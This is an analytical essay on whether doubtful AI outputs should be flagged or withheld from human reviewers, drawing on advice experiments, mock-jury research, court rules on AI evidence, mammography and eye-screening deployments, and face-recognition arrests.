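Bo and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the break-even point on the LSAT questions, if we assume that participants gave up right and wrong first answers equally readily when the advice was bad. Plain advice would then raise their accuracy from 36% to about 78% when it was right and lower it to about 16% when it was wrong. Under this assumption, overall accuracy would be 48%, close to the actual 46%. Plain advice would break even if about 32% of it were right, half the figure for the photographs.

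*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a result even more favourable to showing doubtful outputs. On the 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Showing two answers is a kind of hedge because it makes the model's uncertainty plain. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

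| What people saw | Correct alone | Added when right (points) | Lost when wrong (points) | Break-even | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on a doubtful photograph | 58% | 5 | 9 | 63% | 50% |
| Plain advice on the LSAT | 36% | 42 | 20 | 32% | 50% |
| LSAT advice with disclaimer | 36% | 45 | 16 | 26% | 50% |
| LSAT advice with answer hidden | 36% | 37 | 13 | 26% | 50% |
| Two likeliest answers | 28% | 17 | No loss | None | 38% |

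The break-even point is close to people's own accuracy in most of these rows. The two are equal for a reviewer who accepts every output, and also for one who follows the same share *s* of the advice that differs from her answer, whether that advice is right or wrong. If she is right on a share *a* of cases when working alone and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then g = s(1 − a) and l = sa, so l ÷ (g + l) = a. Vicente and Matute's unassisted participants got 97% of their tissue samples right, and the break-even point there was 93%.

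A developer deciding whether to withhold a class of doubtful outputs could therefore start by measuring how well reviewers do on those cases without the AI. If the AI does better, withholding will probably make decisions worse, however unreliable the outputs look. This comparison underestimates the benefit of withholding when people and the AI make the same mistakes, and overestimates it when people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Showing the AI's two most likely answers was an exception, perhaps because its second choice was sometimes right when its first was wrong. Participants tended to fix on the first answer, so a better display might have helped them more. That experiment also had no group that saw only a single plain answer, so it can't show whether adding the second answer helped.

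On the LSAT, hiding the AI's answer reduced the gain from right answers by about 5 points and the loss from wrong ones by about 7, compared with plain advice. Based on these figures, hiding would be better than plain advice only if the AI were right on fewer than roughly 57% of the questions. The disclaimer does better than hiding at any realistic level of AI accuracy, but Bo and colleagues didn't test the two against each other, and the difference could be chance.

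### The missing experiment

There is little direct evidence on whether to flag a doubtful output or withhold it. Bondi and colleagues found withholding better by about 3 points, while Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment found no significant difference. The results may differ because the flagged photographs in the first experiment came with a definite answer such as "no animal present" rather than a probability near 50%. Neither experiment used the long written answers that people now get from chatbots. Bo and colleagues did use written advice, but they hid or highlighted parts of it without first identifying which answers were doubtful. Wolczynski and colleagues note that there is still little research on how people react to abstention at all.

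A better test would randomly assign people to six groups, all working on the same questions. One group would have no AI, and the other five would use the same language model. For three of those groups, the model would answer every question, with no warning in the first group, a general warning in the second, and warnings on only the doubtful answers in the third. For the last two groups, it would withhold the doubtful answers, with an explanation in only one group. Keeping each person in a single group would prevent one kind of message from changing how they read another, which may have happened with the photographs. Comparing the two withholding groups would show whether the explanation itself does harm, as it may have done for Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians.

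The model should also be about as accurate as a real product. Suppose each person answers 100 questions and the system marks 20 of the model's answers as doubtful, of which 12 are right and 8 are wrong. Of the other 80 answers, 78 are right and 2 are confident errors, so the model is right 90% of the time. The experiment would need about 250 people in each group, or 1,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference on the doubtful questions. This is feasible, since Marcoccia and colleagues recruited twice as many across their five experiments.

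The confident errors are harder to study because there are so few of them. With two per person and the same 250 people per group, researchers could reliably detect only a change of at least about 9 percentage points in how often people accept them. A smaller change could still matter, because both remedies might make people trust unflagged answers more. To detect it, researchers would need many more participants or a longer trial in which the same reviewers encountered confident errors over weeks of ordinary work and had the time and sources to check them.

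## Mock-jury experiments and court rules on unreliable evidence

Long before AI existed, courts had to choose between warning people about unreliable evidence and withholding it from them. If evidence in a jury trial seems untrustworthy, the judge can exclude it or let the jurors hear it and tell them how to treat it. By 1880, the US Supreme Court presumed that jurors follow such instructions. Psychologists have since spent decades testing that presumption on *mock jurors*, volunteers who read or watch a trial and give a verdict.

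In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as misleading the jury, unfair prejudice or wasting time substantially outweigh its value as proof. Rule 105 covers evidence that jurors may use for one purpose but not another, or against one defendant but not another. If a party asks, the judge must give a *limiting instruction*, which tells jurors to keep to the permitted use. Judges can also give an *instruction to disregard*, which tells jurors to ignore something they have already heard, or a *cautionary instruction*, which lets them use the evidence but warns them about its weaknesses.

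Because Rule 403 excludes evidence only when its harm "substantially" outweighs its value, it admits evidence that does slightly more harm than good, unlike the break-even rule. Being able to give an instruction further favors admission, which makes sense only if instructions work. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, by a teacher of evidence law, calls Rule 105 the most powerful of the rules because it can justify admitting almost anything.

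### Telling jurors to disregard what they heard

A good test of an instruction to disregard needs three groups of mock jurors. One never hears the disputed evidence, another hears it and gets the instruction, and a third hears it with no instruction. These conviction rates are invented:

| Mock jurors | Convict |
|---|---|
| Never heard the evidence | 40% |
| Heard it and were told to disregard it | 48% |
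| Heard it with no instruction | 60% |

Here the evidence adds 20 percentage points to the conviction rate, and the instruction removes 12 of them. Someone who compares the second and third groups will report that the instruction works, but someone who looks at the first and second will report that jurors can't disregard what they have heard. Much of the disagreement about instructions arises because people are making different comparisons.

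Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, pooled 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the shift. The remaining effect was small but "quite robust", according to a passage that Temple Law School quotes, and appeared whether the evidence favoured the prosecution or the defence.

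Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better with an instruction to disregard evidence when the judge explains why it is inadmissible. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (1997), Kassin and Sommers compared two reasons for excluding evidence. They had 81 mock jurors read a summary of a murder trial. One group's summary left out a disputed wiretap. In the other three groups' summaries, the judge admitted the wiretap, excluded it as unreliable, or excluded it as illegally obtained. Jurors who read that the wiretap was unreliable were less likely to convict than those who read that it was illegally obtained, and they found the rest of the evidence less incriminating. The "illegal" group behaved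 more like the jurors who read that the judge had admitted the wiretap.

So these jurors responded to the reason for the ruling more than to the ruling itself. An illegal recording can still be accurate, and someone who wants to reach the right verdict has a motive to use it. The result is encouraging for warnings about AI, where the reason for doubt is nearly always unreliability. But each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest remaining influence of the recording on the "unreliable" group. The judge was also talking about one particular recording, so the closest AI equivalent is a warning about a specific output rather than a disclaimer on every page.

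Steblay and colleagues also found that evidence had more influence when a lawyer contested it and the judge then ruled it admissible. Jurors may take the ruling as an endorsement, or the argument may draw attention to the evidence. An AI product that displays "this answer passed our reliability check" might similarly increase the influence of its confident errors.

### Sensitivity and scepticism in confession cases

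Jury researchers use the terms *sensitivity effect* and *scepticism effect* for the safeguards they test, and confessions illustrate the difference. A 2024 meta-analysis of 83 samples with 24,860 people measured effects as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Compared with no confession, a confession given without police coercion increased convictions by 0.70, and a coerced one by 0.34. Jurors therefore discounted coerced confessions by about half without help from the judge.

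Jury instructions reduced convictions when police had coerced the confession but not when they hadn't, which is a sensitivity effect. Expert testimony reduced convictions in both kinds of case, which is a scepticism effect. The expert's worse result on this measure is a little surprising, since an expert can explain far more than a judge's instruction does. Perhaps an hour of testimony on why innocent people confess makes jurors wary of confessions in general.

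Coerced confessions are sometimes true, though, and people also confess falsely without being pressured. The jurors who heard instructions got better at discounting a type of confession that is more often false, but this doesn't show that they reached more correct verdicts. The case materials also described the interrogation, so jurors could see the signs of coercion for themselves. A reviewer reading a chatbot's answer may have no comparable warning sign to look for.

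### The case for trusting instructions

Many judges have harshly criticized the instructions given to jurors about evidence. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all practising lawyers knew the supposed power of these instructions to be "unmitigated fiction", and Judge Learned Hand thought they required mental gymnastics beyond anybody's powers. Sklansky's 2013 law review article, *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, argues that this consensus is wrong.

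He first distinguishes forgetting evidence from not using it. Nobody can forget something on command, and trying to do so tends to fix it in the mind. But judges only ask jurors to leave the evidence out of their reasoning. All of law depends on people being able to do this, since every legal rule makes some facts count and others not. If people couldn't do it, neither could judges. Jurors even have an advantage over a judge because they reason aloud in a group, where one juror can stop another from relying on what they were told to ignore.

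Sklansky also argues that jury instructions can work without working perfectly. Courts often exclude evidence to stop jurors from giving it too much weight, and an instruction that gets them to give it less weight serves that purpose even if some influence remains. Witnesses, lawyers and judges also make mistakes, so Sklansky would ask whether the errors that remain despite an instruction add appreciably to those that trials already contain. He thinks people demand perfection from instructions because they picture the jury as a kind of oracle that any contamination ruins, when it is really a committee.

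Some rules exclude evidence to change how parties behave outside the courtroom, for example by encouraging them to produce more reliable evidence next time. The third part of his argument is that an instruction can preserve most of that incentive if it greatly reduces the value of bad evidence.

Critics who doubt that jurors can disregard evidence often cite the *story model*, developed mainly by the psychologists Reid Hastie and Nancy Pennington. It holds that jurors fit the evidence into a story, which then changes how they see each new piece of evidence. They may keep that story even after being told to disregard some of the evidence behind it. Consistent with this, people in Kassin and Sommers' experiment who read about the illegal wiretap interpreted later evidence as more incriminating. Sklansky thinks the model supports the critics' pessimism less than they suppose.

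Sklansky wrote that instructions "do not work" to describe a view he attacks in the rest of his article. Temple Law School quotes the words as his own claim, in support of a legal brief against relying on instructions.

The 2006 meta-analysis mostly supports his view, since a small remaining effect is what we would expect from an imperfect but useful instruction. But his standard only helps a judge decide whether an instruction is acceptable. If the judge can exclude worthless evidence from the start, even a small remaining effect is an avoidable error. Instructions are most defensible when it is too late to exclude the evidence, or when excluding it would also prevent a proper use.

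Sklansky accepts that some evidence is especially hard to set aside. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the Supreme Court refused to trust jurors to ignore a confession that turned out to be inadmissible. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), it refused to trust them to use a defendant's confession against him but not against his co-defendant. Evidence and AI outputs are probably hardest to ignore when they state the conclusion that the person has to reach.

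The brief quoted by Temple Law School concerned a recorded interrogation in which a detective tells the suspect that the police are confident they have the right person. Courts usually play such a recording and tell jurors not to treat the detective's words as true. In the brief, courts were asked to cut those words and leave the rest. Jain and colleagues took much the same approach in their fact-checking experiment when they showed people the AI's quotations without its verdict. This removed harm that repeated warnings had not removed.

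### A risk score with written cautions

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how courts should handle an algorithm's output at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The company would not disclose how the tool weighed its inputs, so Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the tool's accuracy.

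The court allowed judges to go on seeing the scores but required written cautions in any report that contains them. These cautions tell the judge that

- the company treats the tool's method as a trade secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population
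- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- its users must keep monitoring it and adjusting it as populations change.

The court also ruled that a judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. This rule works like a limiting instruction for judges.

The cautions are more informative than "AI can make mistakes", but they give a judge little help in assessing a particular defendant. They include no error rate. Only the caution about minority offenders indicates which scores to doubt and in which direction they may be wrong, and the judge still has to guess how much to adjust. She will also read the same paragraph in every report. If the cautions have any effect, they seem more likely to make her discount all scores than to help her tell good scores from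 bad ones.

To check this, researchers could give judges files on past defendants whose later behaviour is known, and randomly vary whether each file contains a score and whether the cautions accompany it. They would need to look separately at defendants whom the tool had rated correctly and incorrectly. The group without scores is important here too, because a judge told not to rely on a score might still impose a different sentence from one who never saw it.

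### Proposed Rule 707

In American courts, Rule 702 requires a party calling an expert witness to show that the testimony will help, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert applied reliable methods reliably. If the expert bases her opinion on an AI tool, the tool must meet the same standard. But a party could avoid this requirement by offering the AI's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works.

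Furman chairs the committee, which advises the federal judiciary and proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The revised draft of May 2026 would require anyone offering AI output without an expert to meet the requirements of Rule 702. They would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain the system after all, though in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The judge would consider, among other things, whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. The other side would get notice before the trial.

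This reverses the default in Rule 403, because AI output is excluded until the party offering it shows that it is more likely than not reliable. Exclusion would also give that party a reason to have the tool tested, which is the sort of outside incentive Sklansky describes. Cautioning the jury after an untested output has been admitted gives the party much less reason to test the tool.

The committee's explanatory note also advises judges to consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The reason is that lawyers cannot cross-examine a machine. They can challenge its output by presenting data, calling other experts or pointing out inconsistencies, but jurors never see the machine answer hard questions. The rule would first exclude output from unproven systems, and the warning would then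 address errors that proven systems still make.

Whether that instruction would improve verdicts depends on how a court weighs different mistakes. Suppose a tool that passes the test is right 98% of the time. If all errors count equally, then in the simple model a caution has to remove more than 49 points of harm from wrong outputs for every point of benefit it removes from right ones, which hardly any general warning could do. But if the output incriminates the defendant and the court treats a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold falls to 4.9. A criminal court therefore has a much better reason to accept some scepticism than a company whose errors are about equally harmful in either direction.

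### Objections and current status

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the first version of the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the main complaints. The American Association for Justice feared that a rule on "machine-generated" evidence would cover location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Others pointed out that requiring experts favours whoever can afford them. The Justice Department considered Rule 702 sufficient and the problem speculative, while litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

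The revised draft replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", but the committee decided in May 2026 not to republish it until it had heard from technology experts. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that when the committee heard from them on October 15, the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026).

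Some critics, including the Federal Magistrate Judges Association, suggested only requiring parties to disclose that AI had produced their evidence, so that opponents could investigate it. Taff-Rice (2026), in *You can't cross examine a machine*, replies that knowing where evidence came from isn't enough for a judge to decide whether it is reliable enough to admit. The experiments on chatbot labels gave a similar reason for distinguishing the label "an AI wrote this" from the warning "this may be wrong".

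A committee in Ontario has proposed combining disclosure with a power to exclude. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) explains that parties would have to disclose the system they used, their prompts and how the system's developers trained it. Under the consultation draft, if the other side challenged the evidence's authenticity, the judge would exclude it unless its value as proof exceeded its prejudicial effect. This test is close to the break-even rule, with the burden on the party that wants to use the output.

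Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, would instead extend the rule against hearsay. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his summary, in which he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them to prove that it is true, and Bellin would treat AI statements the same way. Courts would then use the existing hearsay framework to decide which AI statements to admit. According to Furman's report, hearsay law is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and an AI can't be cross-examined. Under Bellin's approach, no one would have to prove a whole system reliable before using a single output. But lawyers designed the hearsay exceptions for human speakers, and the situations in which people tend to be truthful may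 have little to do with those in which a language model is accurate.

### Cautionary instructions about AI evidence

Jurs and DeVito (2024), in *Machines Like Me*, also favor both warning jurors and excluding evidence. They worry that jurors will defer to a seemingly infallible computer, so they propose an instruction with three reminders: AI evidence is only one part of the case, the AI's opinion is only as good as its method, and the jury alone decides whether to accept it. They would exclude the evidence if the system's method is too opaque for a judge to assess.

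Rule 707's drafters were more lenient about opacity. They expected courts to reject most systems that nobody can explain, but would let a party overcome this objection by having an expert show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low. This seems the better test for reducing wrong verdicts, because a method's transparency doesn't guarantee its accuracy, and an opaque method can be accurate. Transparency is useful for a different reason: it helps the other side discover why the output might be wrong in this case. Jurors need that information to be selective about which outputs they trust, and neither of the proposed instructions contains it.

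Courts also recognise that a warning can do harm. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message. The trial judge excluded the demonstration under Rule 403, and an appeals court agreed, because nothing connected it to the messages in his case and it would have cast doubt on text-message screenshots in general. Furman's report cites the decision in discussing deepfakes, AI-made fakes that are hard to detect. If jurors constantly hear that any recording could be fake, guilty people can dismiss genuine ones, which commentators call the "liar's dividend". This is another example of the scepticism effect, which the judge in *Peterson* dealt with by withholding the warning.

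### From jurors to people who review AI outputs every day

The jury studies apply most directly to a rule that forbids a reviewer to use an output she has already seen. Such a rule is like a judge's instruction to disregard evidence, and Steblay and colleagues' results suggest that the output will still influence her slightly. A company that wants to bar an output should therefore keep it off the reviewer's screen or, if that isn't possible, explain why the output is unreliable instead of just citing a policy.

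Sklansky's best argument for jurors applies poorly to people who review AI outputs. A radiologist or claims handler usually works alone, so nobody is there to object when she relies on a score she was supposed to ignore. Jurors also hear an instruction from a judge, in a single case that they know to be serious, while a reviewer may see the same warning thousands of times. But reviewers can often look things up, which jurors are not allowed to do, and over time they may find out which outputs were wrong, whereas jurors rarely learn whether their verdict was correct.

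Mock-jury experiments usually count convictions, and a fall in convictions is an improvement only if the evidence was misleading. Many used evidence that was inadmissible for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Reviewers of AI outputs need to know how often they reject correct ones, and a conviction rate from a fictional trial doesn't measure that. The confession studies come closer because they compare more and less reliable evidence.

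The division of work between judge and jury is perhaps the most useful court practice to borrow. The judge hears the argument about whether evidence is reliable, and if she excludes it before trial, the jurors never learn of it. When a judge sits without a jury, she has to disregard the evidence she excludes. Sklansky cites the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška's suggestion that exclusion rules often ring hollow in such trials for this reason. A hospital would have the same problem if it asked its doctors to look at each AI output and decide whether it was fit to consider.

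### Screening arguments in AI debates

Some AI safety researchers have proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than they are. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides which made the better case. The method fails if the judge finds certain bad arguments persuasive.

O'Keefe has suggested borrowing from evidence law, since courts have long experience of high-stakes debates with fallible human judges. Developers could train AI debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove arguments that broke the rules before the human judge saw them. The second option is a form of exclusion in which, as in a courtroom, one party decides what is admissible and another decides the case. The mediator screens by type of argument, so the method doesn't depend on how confident either AI system is.

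Deciding what to bar is difficult. One reader of the proposal objected that the people who wrote the rules of evidence could have been mistaken about what leads to wrong decisions. O'Keefe replied that most of the rules do aim at finding the truth, with exceptions such as attorney-client privilege. But a rule can aim at the truth without helping to find it. Sklansky notes that there is little evidence that juries overvalue hearsay, even though the fear that they do motivates one of the best-known exclusion rules in law.

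Researchers could use the three-group design to test each candidate rule before a developer adopts it, with questions whose answers they already know. The mix of honest and misleading arguments would have to be realistic, because a rule that screens out misleading arguments also removes good ones. For example, a ban on appeals to authority would stop a dishonest debater from inventing an expert, but would also stop an honest one from citing a real expert who is right.

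## Reports from hospitals and police forces

Most experiments on AI advice take less than a day, and participants seldom lose much by accepting a wrong answer. Hospitals and police forces use AI outputs for years in work with real patients and suspects. Observing them can reveal a remedy's drawbacks, how staff work around it, and how often problems arise when thousands of people use a system.

Observation usually can't isolate the effect of one remedy, because organisations tend to introduce software, training and new procedures together, and staff may choose when to use them. The right answer is also often unknown. If the AI and the radiologists all miss a tumour, nobody finds out until the patient develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.

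### Breast screening with an AI that stays silent on uncertain scans

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the mammograms with a senior colleague at a consensus conference and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023 at 12 sites that added AI software to this process.

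The software scored every scan but gave a prediction only when it was confident:

- It tagged 57% of scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
- It classed 1.5% as highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without AI help. If she saw nothing suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect area marked, and she could then change her decision or keep it.
- It gave no prediction on the remaining 42% or so.

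Radiologists saw the alerts only if they used the software's own image viewer. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted a report from that viewer, and in the control group if neither did.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
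| Women recalled per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had a 17.6% higher detection rate (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and about the same recall rate. Without adjustment, the AI group had clearly more recalls. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose a viewer for each scan and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left the control group with a larger share of difficult scans.

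Eisemann and colleagues therefore changed their planned analysis and weighted the scans by the AI's tag and by which radiologists had read them. They also ran the new analysis on a placebo comparison, where the AI should have made no difference, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way, so this check can't rule out a moderate bias. The authors' affiliations include Vara, which makes the software.

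Even if the adjustment worked perfectly, PRAIM couldn't show that the gain came from withholding the AI's predictions on uncertain scans, because it had no comparison group of radiologists who saw a prediction on every scan.

The alerts may explain most of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them, changed their decision after 1,077, and found 204 cancers in those women. This is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a total gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues believe that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Each alert is a case-level warning, but about a possible mistake by the radiologist, not by the AI. It appears only after the radiologist has formed an opinion, which probably limits automation bias.

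All the radiologists who used the AI viewer had been trained in it, so PRAIM, like the trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training, can't isolate the effect of training.

### Cancers that the AI tagged as normal

A "normal" tag on a scan that shows cancer is a confident error. Radiologists read tagged scans in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans without a prediction. But about 5% of tagged scans went to a consensus conference whether or not radiologists used the AI viewer, so those who used it don't seem to have accepted the tags automatically.

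The AI group found fewer cancers among tagged scans, with 20 in 154,891 (13 per 100,000) compared with 25 in 107,164 (23 per 100,000) in the control group. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36, so the tags may have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. This comparison is rough because it doesn't adjust for differences between radiologists, and the numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the gap. If the loss is real, it is much smaller than the 204 cancers found after alerts.

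Nobody yet knows how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up. They will also look at the women whose radiologists rejected an alert, because some of those women may have had cancer.

The benefit of the extra detections to patients is also uncertain. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. The other 0.4 was invasive cancer, an increase that could be due to chance. Finding and treating a cancer that would never have caused harm harms the patient, but it is counted as a success in the table.

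Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Similarly, in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about improved accuracy. The calculation by Eisemann and colleagues assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans in the same way, but their work would change considerably if more than half the scans, nearly all of them healthy, were removed.

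### Rejected eye scans in Thailand

Refusing poor input is another form of exclusion, and an early field study showed how much it can burden patients. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists to check them for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, whose assessment could take up to ten weeks. Google's AI could give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses using the AI in 11 clinics.

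Google had designed the system to reject images below a certain quality so that it wouldn't diagnose from bad scans. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing images. They were especially frustrated when they thought a rejected scan showed no disease and the referral was unnecessary.

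It is unclear from these accounts how often the nurses were right about that, or how many wrong diagnoses the system would have made from the rejected images. The field study therefore documents the problems the refusals caused, but not how much they helped. Patients can lose their sight if retinopathy is missed, so some refusals were probably justified.

Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers responded by changing the study's protocol so that an eye specialist would review a rejected image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone referred her. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, which lowered the penalty for a rejection in Chow's rule and made a strict quality threshold easier to justify. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to cope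 with imperfect images.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* was a prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020. As a safety measure, specialists checked every image, even when the AI gave a result. The screening led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. Checking every image protects patients against the AI's confident errors, but it uses the specialists' time that the system was supposed to save.

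Poor images also caused trouble at a hospital in India, where they often prevented Google's tool from producing a diagnosis, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by HealthExec.

### Face-recognition matches as investigative leads

Police use face-recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. Departments commonly give officers a general warning to treat a match as an investigative lead, not an identification. In many places, officers must also find other evidence before they arrest anyone, which partly restricts how they can use a match.

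The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people on the basis of a facial recognition match without other evidence, contrary to local standards. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarises the investigation. In most cases, officers hadn't gathered basic information such as alibis, and they ignored evidence that contradicted the match. The investigation found eight wrongful arrests.

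The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes several such cases. Christopher Gatlin spent more than 16 months in jail in Missouri after a reported misidentification, and prosecutors didn't drop the charges until March 2024. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail after Miami police arrested him for check fraud in July 2024. In Maryland, Alonzo Sawyer's wife provided evidence that reportedly cleared him of an assault.

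These arrests show that the label "lead only" doesn't reliably prevent overreliance, even when a wrong decision can put someone in jail. Like the written cautions on risk scores in *Loomis*, the label doesn't help an officer identify which matches to doubt. But it is a clear instruction to look for more evidence, and the failures are partly due to officers not following it.

### What the known wrongful arrests leave out

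Eight cases can't establish how often police overrely on face recognition. Journalists learn about a wrongful arrest when the case collapses or the person sues. They are much less likely to hear about an innocent person who accepted a plea deal, or about a detective who checked an alibi and dropped a bad lead. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that the Post considered its eight cases "probably a small sample of the problem" because most departments don't have to disclose their use of the software.

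An earlier Post investigation obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal cases in which police had used face recognition. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* reports that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants the technology had been used, so some people may never have learned that a match led to their arrest. Dividing the eight wrongful arrests by 1,000 would not give an error rate, because the arrests and the records came from separate investigations and neither is a random sample.

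Nor can the cases show that the label has no effect. Officers might have made many more wrongful arrests without it.

EFF, a digital-rights group, cites the Post's findings to argue that police should not use face recognition at all. A ban would prevent every wrongful arrest caused by a match, but police would also lose the correct leads, which nobody has reliably counted. EFF also opposes police use for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so better error figures wouldn't resolve all its objections.

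### Detroit's limits

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false match, even though the report naming him stated that it was a lead and not a positive identification. The city later settled his lawsuit for $300,000 without admitting liability, according to the AI Incident Database.

In the 2024 settlement, Detroit accepted stricter limits on police use of face recognition. Officers may not arrest someone solely because of a match, or because a witness picked that person out of a photo lineup held directly after the match. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold such a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant.

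The lineup rule addresses a problem that simply requiring more evidence would not. The software selects people who look like the person in the picture, so even a wrong match probably resembles the culprit, and a witness may well choose him too. The officer then appears to have two pieces of evidence, but both depend on the same resemblance. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists make a similar mistake when they treat an AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen themselves.

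There seems to be no published evaluation of whether the limits have worked. A fall in wrongful arrests would be encouraging, but officers might have used the software less, or fewer cases might have come to light. A useful evaluation would count searches, matches, arrests and cleared suspects before and after the settlement. It would also count the guilty suspects whom police did not arrest because the police lacked independent evidence.

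### When warnings multiply

There is limited laboratory evidence on whether people stop noticing AI disclaimers, but hospitals have long experience with too many warnings. Software for prescribing drugs displays an alert when, for example, two drugs may interact dangerously. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert and keep the order as it is. These alerts concern the doctor's own order rather than an AI's answer, but they show how people can respond to case-level warnings when they see many of them.

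O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with rates ranging from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies. The review is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system whose inpatient software produced 53,106 pop-up alerts a month. Staff spent about 71 hours in total handling them, or less than five seconds per alert. In a survey reported in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing them unread.

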